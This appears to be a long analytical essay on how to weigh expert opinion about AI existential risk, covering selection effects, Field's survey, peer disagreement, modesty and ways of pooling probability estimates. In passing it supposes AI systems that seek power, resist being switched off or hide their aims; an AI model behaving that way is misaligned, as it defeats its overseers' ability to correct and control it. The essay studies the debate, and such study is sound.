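Most of the people who know the literature on AI risk best are worried. Those who accept the risk argument often take this as a sign that the argument persuades anyone who studies it properly, and they say that sceptical experts have not engaged with it. Mitchell got this response after the Munk Debate in June 2023, where she and LeCun argued that AI is not an existential threat, and Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it is. In an online discussion, *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, one participant suggested that she might be "uninformed of the key arguments" and should listen to one of Yampolskiy's podcasts. She had published a criticism of some of those arguments more than three years earlier.

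Sceptics can answer that someone who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd won't spend months reading about it, so most of those who do were already sympathetic when they started. Their agreement may therefore only reflect who chose to read.

### How a field can fill with believers

Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers hear about AI risk for the first time, and 100 of them find it plausible. Half of those 100 go on to study it, but only 2% of the other 900 do.

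| First impression | Researchers | Share who study the risk | Number who study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Implausible | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.8% | 68 |

If nobody changes their mind, about 74% of those who studied the risk are believers (50 of 68), compared with about 5% of those who didn't (50 of 932). This difference looks like impressive evidence for the arguments, even though they persuaded nobody in this example.

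Studying the arguments could even make people less worried without removing the gap. If 20 of the 50 believers stopped believing in the risk and none of the 18 doubters started, 44% of those who studied the risk would still believe in it.

But study could also produce the same 74% without any selection. Suppose a lottery picks the 68 researchers, so that about seven find the risk plausible at the start. If the arguments then persuade 43 of the other 61, there are again 50 believers. A survey taken only at the end would give the same result in both cases.

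*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, argues that selection would happen even if all experts were perfectly rational and shared the same values and starting assumptions. People come across different evidence by chance and choose the field where learning more seems most valuable. Research on a danger seems more valuable to people who think the danger is real, so those who happened to see evidence for it are more likely to become experts on it.

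The essay reports that 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents to a large survey of philosophers. Hardly any atheists would change their minds on hearing this, because many of the specialists presumably believed before they chose the subject. The essay also warns against judging by eloquence. Its author doesn't believe in homeopathy, but expects a homeopath to sound better informed in a public debate.

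A commenter objected to another of the essay's examples, string theory, because physicists reliably reach a consensus once good evidence is available. This objection fairly limits the argument, since selection does less damage where an experiment can prove a whole field wrong and force even those who joined as believers to give up. Nobody has an experiment like that for existential risk. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a post whose author agrees with some of the arguments for worrying about the long-term future, adds that many of those arguments are qualitative, which makes selection among their supporters more dangerous.

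### Why every sceptic seems to be making a mistake

Most people decide whether to study AI risk in stages, hearing a little and then deciding whether to hear more. The economist Philip Trammell described the effect of this in a blog post, which *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length.

In Trammell's model, people who find the first arguments weak drop out. The rest raise their remaining objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again whether to stay. Each person judges an argument's strength with a random error that averages zero, and at each round those who overrate the argument are more likely to stay. Most of those who stay to hear the advanced arguments may therefore end up convinced, even if most people chosen at random and made to hear every argument would not be.

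A long argument makes this worse. If an argument has six steps, like Carlsmith's, and 80% of the people who hear each step accept it, then 262 out of 1,000 people will accept all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.262). The other 738 drop out along the way, 200 of them at the first step and 66 at the last. Believers can truthfully tell each sceptic that four out of five people who considered her objection disagreed with it, even though nearly three-quarters of the 1,000 rejected the argument at some step.

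We can't tell from this pattern whether the argument is sound, because it would look the same if all six premises were true and people misjudged each one a fifth of the time. But Trammell's model does undermine the confidence that believers get from finding that each sceptic's particular objection is unpopular.

Some people study AI risk at length and remain sceptical. The economist Robin Hanson has written about it for years, so nobody can reasonably say he hasn't engaged. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* professes "huge respect" for Hanson's rationality but says his latest arguments did nothing to reduce its author's worry. That may be because the arguments were weak, but the author had already been on Yudkowsky's side for some time and would probably have found them less convincing than a newcomer would.

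Raemon, who commented on Noosphere89's post, thinks such critics engaged badly with the arguments. Raemon was slow to accept the case for AI risk because clever arguments can be convincing without being true. Part of what changed Raemon's mind, over four years, was reading replies by Hanson and others, who didn't seem to understand the main points. This is a better reason than a count of believers because it depends on what the critics wrote, which an outsider can check by reading a critic and a reply side by side. But someone who has spent four years with a literature may also have learned from it which points are the main ones. Raemon now thinks that some critics have dealt with most of the main points.

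In the same discussion, a writer called 1a3orn suggests why good criticism may be scarce. If the early steps of a case put people off, its later steps will meet fewer objections, because the likely critics have left. 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible story drives away everyone except the people most likely to pay, though a case can lose its critics this way without anyone being dishonest.

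An essay in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* shows how early a critic can stop engaging with the case for AI risk. The essayist has a very different disposition from many people who worry about AI, and distrusts Yudkowsky partly because he wrote "a frankly awful retelling of Harry Potter". The quality of his fiction has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but a capable critic who gives up for that reason will never test the rest of the argument.

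### What Field's survey can and can't show

Field tried to find out whether sceptical experts know the arguments they reject. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported his survey.

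He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents to seek resources and survival whatever their goals. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or very well. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which understates how many had.

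Many of them seem to have known the idea but not the term, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. People also had trouble with the machine-learning terms, and 43% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety terms, but the relationship was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). For the alignment problem, the best known of the four safety terms, the correlation was just −0.10. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but his figures don't support this.

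He suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be right, but the correlation would also appear if disagreement came first. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool that people can always switch off has little reason to read about systems that resist being switched off. Having colleagues who work on AI safety could also make people more worried and more familiar with the jargon, even if learning the jargon didn't add to their worry.

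The safety researchers in the sample make it even harder to tell which way the causation runs. They know the terms because of their work, and they presumably chose that work because they took the danger seriously. Asked on a scale of 1 to 5 whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. In a sample this small, a few of them could produce much of a correlation as weak as −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference to everyone else.

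#### The reading task

Field also ran an experiment, which can show direction because chance decided who read what. Each respondent got one of four short texts:

- an excerpt by Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mainly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner vividly describes a near future with very powerful AI
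- for comparison, a *WIRED* article about the malicious use of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not do clearly better than the *WIRED* article. Respondents liked Russell's excerpt best.

The experiment could only have detected a large effect. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. The 24 people who quit along the way may also have been those who disliked the reading, which would be Trammell's problem on a small scale.

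Some of the participants who stayed had clearly engaged with what they read and rejected it. One objected that nobody can predict the future by extending a trend line, and another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." So a brief introduction probably won't persuade many sceptical experts. We can't tell from Field's experiment whether months of study would.

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2023) doubts that argument normally works as John Stuart Mill thought it could, by changing the minds of people who truly disagree, usually for the better. She examines two people whose outlook changed partly because of arguments, and finds that this happened only under favourable social conditions. That is a reason to expect a short text by a stranger to change few minds, whereas a group of friendly, well-read people who worry about AI may provide those conditions.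 Someone who joins such a group and becomes worried may have both learned something true and yielded to social pressure, and may not be able to say how much each contributed.

### Who has been looking for arguments?

Even someone who has read everything about AI risk can weigh only the arguments people have found. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that people had put far more effort into finding arguments for AI risk than against it. He was debating Rob Bensinger, who worked in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Sempere observed that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to argue the other side. He also suspected that social pressure played a part, because people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often become more worried about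 AI.

Bensinger replied that critics may have put in more effort in total, but that their effort was shallower. People find different arguments when they want to win a casual conversation at work than when they work on a question full time. He also thought the imbalance mattered less as the debate got older. Working ten times as hard as the other side makes a big difference when people are looking for the tenth argument, but much less when they are looking for the thousandth. Having many arguments for a claim is not itself a sign of bias, since people also repeat arguments because they are correct.

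In making the point about shallow effort, Bensinger concedes much of Sempere's complaint that nobody worked full-time on the other side. His argument about diminishing returns is more convincing, at least for abstract questions that people have argued over for decades, such as whether power is useful for almost any goal. It is weaker where the evidence comes from new AI systems, because these appear every few months and the side with more staff will usually interpret each result first.

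He also disputed the idea that MIRI exists to make people pessimistic. By his account, its founders wanted to bring about AGI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky decided within a few years that AGI was dangerous, although most of the people around him were enthusiastic about technology. MIRI's first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, later withdrew his support because he found the organisation too gloomy. If this is accurate, Yudkowsky changed his mind after thinking about the problem, and against MIRI's financial interest, so he didn't study the risk because he already believed in it. People who joined MIRI once it was famous for its warnings may have done so because they already believed in the risk.

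Sempere (2025) repeated the charge of bias in a short post, writing that some people badly want particular accounts of the danger to be right and "kind of bend evidence to fit their notions".

### The people who build AI

Bensinger thinks the most important selection effect skews expert opinion towards less worry. Outsiders naturally turn to machine-learning researchers for an opinion, and these researchers far outnumber specialists in existential risk. Their careers also go more smoothly if AI isn't frightening.

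Self-selection can also make the people who build AI less worried than the group they came from. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 computing graduates think AI could well cause a catastrophe. One in five of them takes a job building advanced AI, compared with half of the other 800. The companies end up with 40 worried employees and 400 unworried ones. About 9% of the builders are worried, compared with 20% of the graduates, even though everyone is sincere and nobody has changed their mind.

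Temperament may sort people in the same way. Field quotes the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety from a philosophical one. Engineers start from problems that current systems already have, or from minor problems that are likely to get worse. Philosophers are more willing to ask what extremely advanced systems would do, even if nothing like them exists yet. The risk argument is largely about such systems, so people who like the engineering approach will tend to find it speculative. They are also the people most likely to enjoy building AI.

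Financial interest adds to this after people take the job. In Field's survey, 36% of the industry respondents wanted more powerful AI as fast as possible, compared with 23% of the academics. But only 18 respondents were from industry, so the difference could easily be chance, and people who wanted fast progress may have chosen industry for that reason.

Altman, Amodei and Musk, who head leading AI companies, put the chance of doom at least as high as the median AI researcher does. If careers and money explained everything, they should be the least worried. They may be honest about a danger they would prefer not to exist, or they may be advertising their products. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces bold claims about AI to the field's early days and attributes them partly to researchers' worldviews and partly to opportunism.

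A third explanation is selection. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe, and attracted founders who already took the danger seriously. Their leaders' warnings therefore don't independently confirm what risk researchers say, because many of these leaders came from the same circles as the researchers and read the same arguments.

Explaining people's opinions by self-interest requires care. Bensinger remarks that an honest look at someone's incentives should sometimes reveal behaviour opposite to what those incentives predict. A critic who attributes a company's reassurances to greed and its warnings to hype can explain anything the company might say, and so learns nothing from its statements.

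Donations have also influenced the worried side. The Point names Sam Bankman-Fried as one of the most generous funders of AI risk research before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, though his downfall is not evidence that AI is safe.

### How to tell learning from selection

The cleanest test would be to choose at random who studies the arguments. Organisers could recruit 1,000 AI researchers without telling them the subject, and record their views at the start so that nobody has to recall them later. They would then pay a random half to spend several weeks studying the best material from both sides, and the rest to study something unrelated. Everyone would answer the same questions again at the end, including those who gave up halfway, because leaving them out would restore the filter that Trammell describes.

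If 10% of the researchers find the risk plausible at the start, each half contains about 50 of them. If each half still contains about 50 at the end, studying the arguments has made no overall difference, and the high level of belief among specialists is probably due to selection. If the group that studied the arguments now has 200 and the other group has 50, study has persuaded about 150 people. If the number in the group that studied the arguments falls to 20, that would mean the arguments look worse on closer inspection.

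No large experiment has tested whether studying AI risk makes people believe in it. When researchers paid forecasters to spend weeks discussing the risk, few changed their estimates much, which suggests that study may only modestly raise or lower people's estimates.

Even a perfect experiment would measure only whether the arguments persuade people. Flawed arguments can be persuasive, so someone also has to look hard for the flaws. The most useful critics would be able people who initially found the risk implausible and who are paid the same whatever they conclude. They would have to be recruited, because people who volunteer to spend a year on AI risk are likely to be sympathetic already. Karnofsky's commissioned reviews were a step in this direction, but some of the reviewers came from inside the field.

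If people were paid to criticise the case for AI existential risk, the absence of a refutation would be much more informative. If some of these critics became worried themselves, that would be better evidence than agreement among any number of people who were worried from the start.

For now, an outsider can learn most from people whose earlier opinion is on record and who later changed it. Yudkowsky is one, if Bensinger's history of MIRI is right. But well-known converts are also a selected group, because people who study the risk, are not convinced it is real and go back to other work rarely write about it.

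## How far should disagreement among experts move your own estimate?

In a 2024 video, Geoffrey Hinton said that he puts the risk of an AI catastrophe above 50%, but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He added that a figure that took account of everybody he knows would be about 10 to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes only the higher figure. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reports 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades.

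Both sources quote Hinton accurately. The higher figure is his own reading of the evidence, and the lower one allows for the chance that he has misjudged it. Philosophers disagree about whether people should make this kind of adjustment and how large it should be.

### Two equally good judges

The dispute is mainly about epistemic peers, people equally well placed to answer a question. Kelly (2006) borrowed the term from Gary Gutting, who applied it to people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly adds that peers must also have equal exposure to the evidence and arguments.

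Suppose two peers watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. It seems both should suspend judgement until they learn more, which is what the "equal weight view" requires (Kelly 2010). That view is the best-known form of conciliationism, which holds that learning of a peer's disagreement should move you toward the peer's opinion.

Elga (2006) defends equal weight in *Reflection and Disagreement*. If, before thinking about a question, you would have given yourself a one-half chance of being right in a disagreement with a particular person, he argues that you should still give yourself one half once you find that you disagree. Otherwise, you could come to think yourself the better judge merely by noting each disagreement and assuming that the other person had made the mistake. David Christensen, another conciliationist, requires your reasons for discounting a peer to be independent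 of the reasoning in dispute. On this view, LeCun couldn't use his own argument that AI is safe as grounds for concluding that Hinton had made a mistake.

The steadfast view is that you may sometimes keep your opinion even though a peer rejects it. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar attitude in 2023, when he put the chance of AI doom at 70% and called people who put it below about 20% very unreasonable. Thomas Kelly, who gives the steadfast side its main arguments, objects that equal weight lets people turn bad beliefs into reasonable ones by averaging them. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but we both misread it, and I arrive at 70% and you at 90%. Under equal weight we should both adopt 80%, though neither of us had a good reason to be anywhere near it. Kelly also finds it odd that someone who weighed the evidence correctly should have to move as far as someone who didn't.

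*Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) defends the "Total Evidence View", on which a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and the peer's opinion, so we can't ignore our peers.

Both sides of this debate have trouble with AI risk because it is hard to tell which experts are peers. People who disagree about the size of the risk usually also disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, how fast they will improve and what anyone could do to stop them. If Hinton and LeCun each set aside everything the other disputes, they have little left to judge each other's reliability by.

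Kelly's objections also help the disputants more than they help a layperson. Someone who has weighed the evidence well may be entitled to keep their view, but an outsider can't tell which disputant has done so and has no careful assessment of their own to rely on.

### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks to humanity, takes conciliation about as far as it can go in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all the other's reasons. Adam still puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. Oliver hasn't seen the tree but knows they are equally good judges, so he should say 60%. If they had the same argument about 10,000 trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by favouring either one.

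Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because the right answer can't depend on whose brain you have. If Adam moves back up because he still finds the shape of the leaves convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since he already used them to reach his 80%.

Most people reading about AI risk are in Oliver's position. Lewis's rule for them is to find the people most likely to know the answer, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He also warns against dismissing experts as biased. Someone who shows that economists are ideologically biased still has to answer "How are you better?", because an amateur may have the same biases and know less economics. The same goes for a reader who dismisses AI researchers because of their salaries, or safety researchers because of their social circle.

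Since the experts on AI disagree, Lewis's rule doesn't support dismissing the risk. He calls himself an atheist but gives God's existence a probability of about 10%, partly because some very capable and well-informed people believe. By similar reasoning, a modest reader could hardly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million when Bengio has put it at around 20%, or at 99% when LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

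Brian Weatherson (2013) points out an awkward consequence of conciliationism in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Some philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who holds it has to become less confident in it. Lewis replies that many theories of belief run into trouble when applied to themselves, and he makes an exception for the principle of modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant. This exception is a defect in a general theory of rationality, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim that Oliver will make smaller errors if he says 60%.

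### Ten experts or one expert ten times

Averaging opinions works because separate errors partly cancel. If people independently guess the number of sweets in a jar, the expected error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. With ten guesses, it is about a third of one person's expected error, and with a hundred, it is a tenth.

Averaging experts' estimates doesn't cancel the errors they share. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten experts is only as accurate as the average of about 1.8 independent ones. Even the average of a thousand would be less accurate than the average of two independent experts.

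The difference is larger still if each verdict counts as separate evidence. Take the reader who began with odds of 1:9 that the risk argument was sound and halved them when an expert dismissed it. Ten independent dismissals would reduce the odds to 1:9,216, or about 0.01%. If nine of the ten experts had only repeated the first, the odds would stay at 1:18, or about 5.3%. Similarly, on the earlier assumptions, ten independent warnings would make the reader almost certain that the argument was sound, while ten copies of one warning would count as only one. Real experts fall somewhere in between, since they read the same papers and talk to each other but also do some thinking of their own.

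People can copy each other without meaning to. Lewis supposes that Adam announces 80% and that Beatrice, whose own impression is 40%, takes Lewis's advice and announces the average, 60%. Charlie's own impression is 40%, and when he averages the three figures he gets 60%. The average of the three original impressions is 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because Beatrice's 60% already includes Adam's estimate, so he has counted Adam one and a half times.

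Lewis's remedy is to distinguish a person's "credence by my lights", which is more useful to anyone collecting opinions, from their credence all things considered, which is the one to act on. Hinton helpfully gave both, putting the risk at more than 50% by his own lights and at 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of sceptics. A survey should use the higher figure, because averaging the lower one with the opinions of those same sceptics would count them twice. A minister who wants to know what Hinton believes all things considered should use the lower figure.

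The distinction also answers the worry that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. A researcher can spend years on an unpopular theory, and argue for it, while accepting that it is probably wrong.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He accepts that amateurs can't normally predict share prices better than the market, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. But many institutions lack this kind of correction. He thinks an outsider can sometimes see that such an institution is failing, and his main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he considered badly wrong.

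Yudkowsky also thinks modesty ignores evidence. He argues that someone who has studied probability and practised avoiding common biases should take this into account when judging how reliable they are. Defenders of modesty point out that cranks also believe they reason better than average, so believing this about yourself shows nothing. Yudkowsky compares this to dreaming. People who are asleep often think they are awake, and if that thought were your only evidence, you would have to give about a one-in-three chance that you are asleep now, but you have much better evidence than that.

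Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God when most people do. The man replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky took this to show that modest people also rely on their own judgement, at least when they decide whom to defer to. Lewis's version of modesty is less exposed to this objection, because he gives more weight to well-informed people and discounts beliefs picked up from neighbours. But he concedes that working out these weights can start to look a lot like thinking about the question itself.

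Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what you have already spent on it), although his colleague Anna Salamon had heard all his reasons and still thought they should improvise one and see what happened. His script failed, and since then he has been much slower to overrule her when she still disagrees after hearing his reasons. He thinks such specific evidence about a person's judgement is a better guide than a general rule of deferring to the majority or to the eminent.

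Lewis says Yudkowsky's position depends on two claims, that experts fail fairly often and that we can reliably tell when they do. The first is plausible for AI, because machine-learning researchers make their careers by building systems that work, and nobody rewards them for accurately estimating the chance of extinction. The second is much harder to defend, since nobody rewards people who warn about AI for accuracy either. Lewis also doubts the Bank of Japan example, because Yudkowsky took the argument from a recognised authority. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky himself acknowledges how easily his method goes wrong, telling sloppy reasoners, "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it."

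His dreaming example is a good reason to allow exceptions to modesty. But to claim an exception, you need evidence that you are reliable on this kind of question, and few people have evidence of that as strong as their evidence that they are awake. Most readers will do better to give the experts' opinions more weight than their own and accept the uncertainty that results.

### Two ways to take an average

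"Take the average" is an incomplete instruction when experts are far apart. In one forecasting study, the median estimate of an AI catastrophe was 0.12% among the sceptical participants and 20% among the worried ones. The arithmetic mean of these figures is about 10%. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts both to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root:

0.12% = odds of about 0.0012, and 20% = odds of 0.25

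pooled odds = √(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%

So the same two opinions give a risk of one in ten or one in sixty.

The arithmetic mean suits a reader who thinks that one group is right but has no idea which. For that reader, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is close to zero. The exact size of the low estimate hardly affects the mean. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the mean would still be about 10%.

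The geometric mean of odds suits a reader who thinks both groups are partly right about how strongly the evidence points one way or the other. It treats the gap between 0.12% and 0.0012% as a large difference of opinion, so if the lower estimate fell from the first to the second, the pooled figure would fall from 1.7% to about 0.17%. If both groups learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds also double, which isn't generally true when taking the arithmetic mean of probabilities. But one extreme estimate can dominate the result, and a single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero.

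In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty about AI catastrophe, its writer defends the geometric mean of odds as the default but grants that there is a reasonable argument for the arithmetic mean. The choice depends on why the experts disagree. The arithmetic mean makes more sense if they disagree about a yes-or-no matter, such as whether power-seeking is a real tendency of advanced AI, and the geometric mean makes more sense if they agree on the considerations but weigh them differently.

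Neither rule can give an answer outside the range of the estimates, but sometimes the right answer lies outside it. Suppose two people start out thinking a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Each sees a different set of flips and becomes 70% confident that it favours heads. Their combined evidence should make them about 84% confident. Experts on AI mostly rely on the same evidence, so a reader has less reason to choose an estimate more extreme than their average.

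The choice of rule also affects our estimate of how much weight Hinton gave his own opinion. Suppose that he moved from 50% to 15% because the people he knows average 5%, the median in several of the AI Impacts surveys. He then gave his own opinion about 22% of the weight if he used an arithmetic mean, or about 41% if he used a geometric mean of odds. Either is far more than an equal share among many experts, so he would be much less modest than Lewis recommends. But the people he knows may be more worried than the typical researcher. If they average 15%, he has deferred to them completely.

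### An estimate is only as good as its argument

A very low probability can be misleading even if every step of the calculation looks right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Readers want to know the probability of the disaster, which has to allow for a flawed argument:

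risk = (chance argument is sound × risk if sound) + (chance argument is flawed × risk if flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

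Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the explosion was 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Physicists ran an American particle accelerator for five years while relying on a flawed safety argument. They had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here, but overlooked that people could only observe this on a planet that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were.

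Now suppose that a sceptic's argument puts the risk from AI at 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 10%, the total is:

(0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 10%) ≈ 0.6%

The reader's estimate should therefore be about six times the sceptic's. Ord and colleagues note that the same correction lowers extremely high estimates. The table shows its effect on both low and high estimates, again assuming a 10% risk if the argument fails.

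| Risk according to the argument | Result with a 5% chance of a flaw | Result with a 50% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 55% |

Allowing a 5% chance of error multiplies the sceptic's risk by six. It barely lowers a prediction of near-certain doom, but it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to about 5%, which is nearly as large a change in proportion. A 5% chance of error is also low for an argument about machines that nobody has built. Physicists can test many of the theories behind an accelerator's safety report, whereas few tests bear directly on whether a superhuman AI would seize power.

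The least certain number is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it is even for particle accelerators. If the figure for AI were 1% instead of 10%, the sceptic's 0.1% would rise only to about 0.15%. So the correction mainly keeps people from being more certain than their arguments allow, and can't settle the dispute if they already disagree about how dangerous to consider AI when they have no good argument to go on.

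A sceptic can strengthen a low estimate with a second argument that still works if the first fails. One safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, argued that any black holes it made would decay. If they didn't, current physics makes it unlikely that they would lose their electric charge. And if they did lose it, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

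A sceptic about AI might likewise argue that AI systems won't seek power and, separately, that people could contain them if they did. If each argument has an independent 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%, and the 0.1% estimate rises to about 0.125%. But the arguments may not be independent, because both could fail if an AI were unexpectedly good at hiding its aims.

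### Are the probabilities worth having?

All of this arithmetic needs probabilities to work with. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments shouldn't rely on them. They see three ways to justify a probability, and think none works here:

- Induction uses the frequency of similar events. Insurers can do this with car accidents, but there has never been anything similar to extinction caused by AI.
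- Deduction uses a reliable theory. Astronomers can combine physics with thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.
- Subjective judgement relies on the forecaster's intuition. Without either of the other two, Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a guess.

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives an example of the first difficulty. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

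Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Identifying the better forecaster from their scores with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. The first rule also gives forecasters a reason to err on the high side, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

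Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials use the numbers. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan counted herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to address the risk, through policies that would be worthwhile even if it were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

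One reader asked in reply whether the same uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and governments should presumably also want policies that would be good if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't help us estimate how large the risk is.

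*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, though they had no large statistical trials to support them. The paper argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is right, but postponing a launch means giving up much less than halting a technology does, and the engineers knew far more about rockets than anyone knows about superintelligence.

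A product manager at Metaculus, the forecasting website, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people see who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. This is a good reason to forecast the next few years of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't answer their point about extinction.

A more promising response is to stop asking for a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that these estimates have little empirical evidence behind them, but thinks experts' guesses may still be the best evidence available. He recommends other tools for handling the uncertainty. For example, a government could ask which policies would be worthwhile if the risk were 0.12%, 20% or somewhere in between.

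In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares object to single numbers for a different reason. Two people can both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, one because they think nobody could prevent it and the other because they think people could but won't. Pooling their figures would hide this difference, which a minister needs to know because only the second view leaves the minister much to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is convincing against anyone who treats a 10% risk estimate as a measurement, but it applies equally to an estimate of 0.1%. A sceptic can use it to reject an argument for drastic policy that relies on a high estimate, but not to show that the risk is low.

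### Disagreement as a sign of immaturity

Yudkowsky and Soares think the experts' disagreement is itself a bad sign. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that it fits a young field in a state like alchemy better than a mature science. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, where they say roughly 100 out of 100 scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe.

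They admit that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists still arguing about the basic properties of matter weren't about to build an atomic bomb, because building one requires understanding how it works. AI is different, they argue, because companies "grow" powerful systems without understanding what happens inside them. They ask us to imagine physicists who could grow bombs in this way, setting off larger and larger explosions while still disagreeing about the basic principles.

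Disagreement among experts is good evidence that a field is immature, but much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose experts would be this divided in 90% of immature fields and 10% of mature ones. A reader who began undecided about whether the field was mature should now be 90% sure that it is immature. If that reader thinks the risk is 10% in an immature field and 5% in a mature one, learning about the disagreement raises their overall estimate only from 7.5% to 9.5%. The estimate would rise more if immaturity made AI much more dangerous, but the disagreement is no evidence of that, and the case for it has to come from the argument about systems nobody understands.

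The Manhattan Project is also a poor comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed how a hundred scientists would answer rather than polling them, and the question they imagined is easy because everyone knows that bombs are meant to destroy things. AI companies are trying to make something useful, and experts disagree about whether it will do terrible harm by accident. Nuclear scientists also found questions about accidents harder, as the Castle Bravo test showed.

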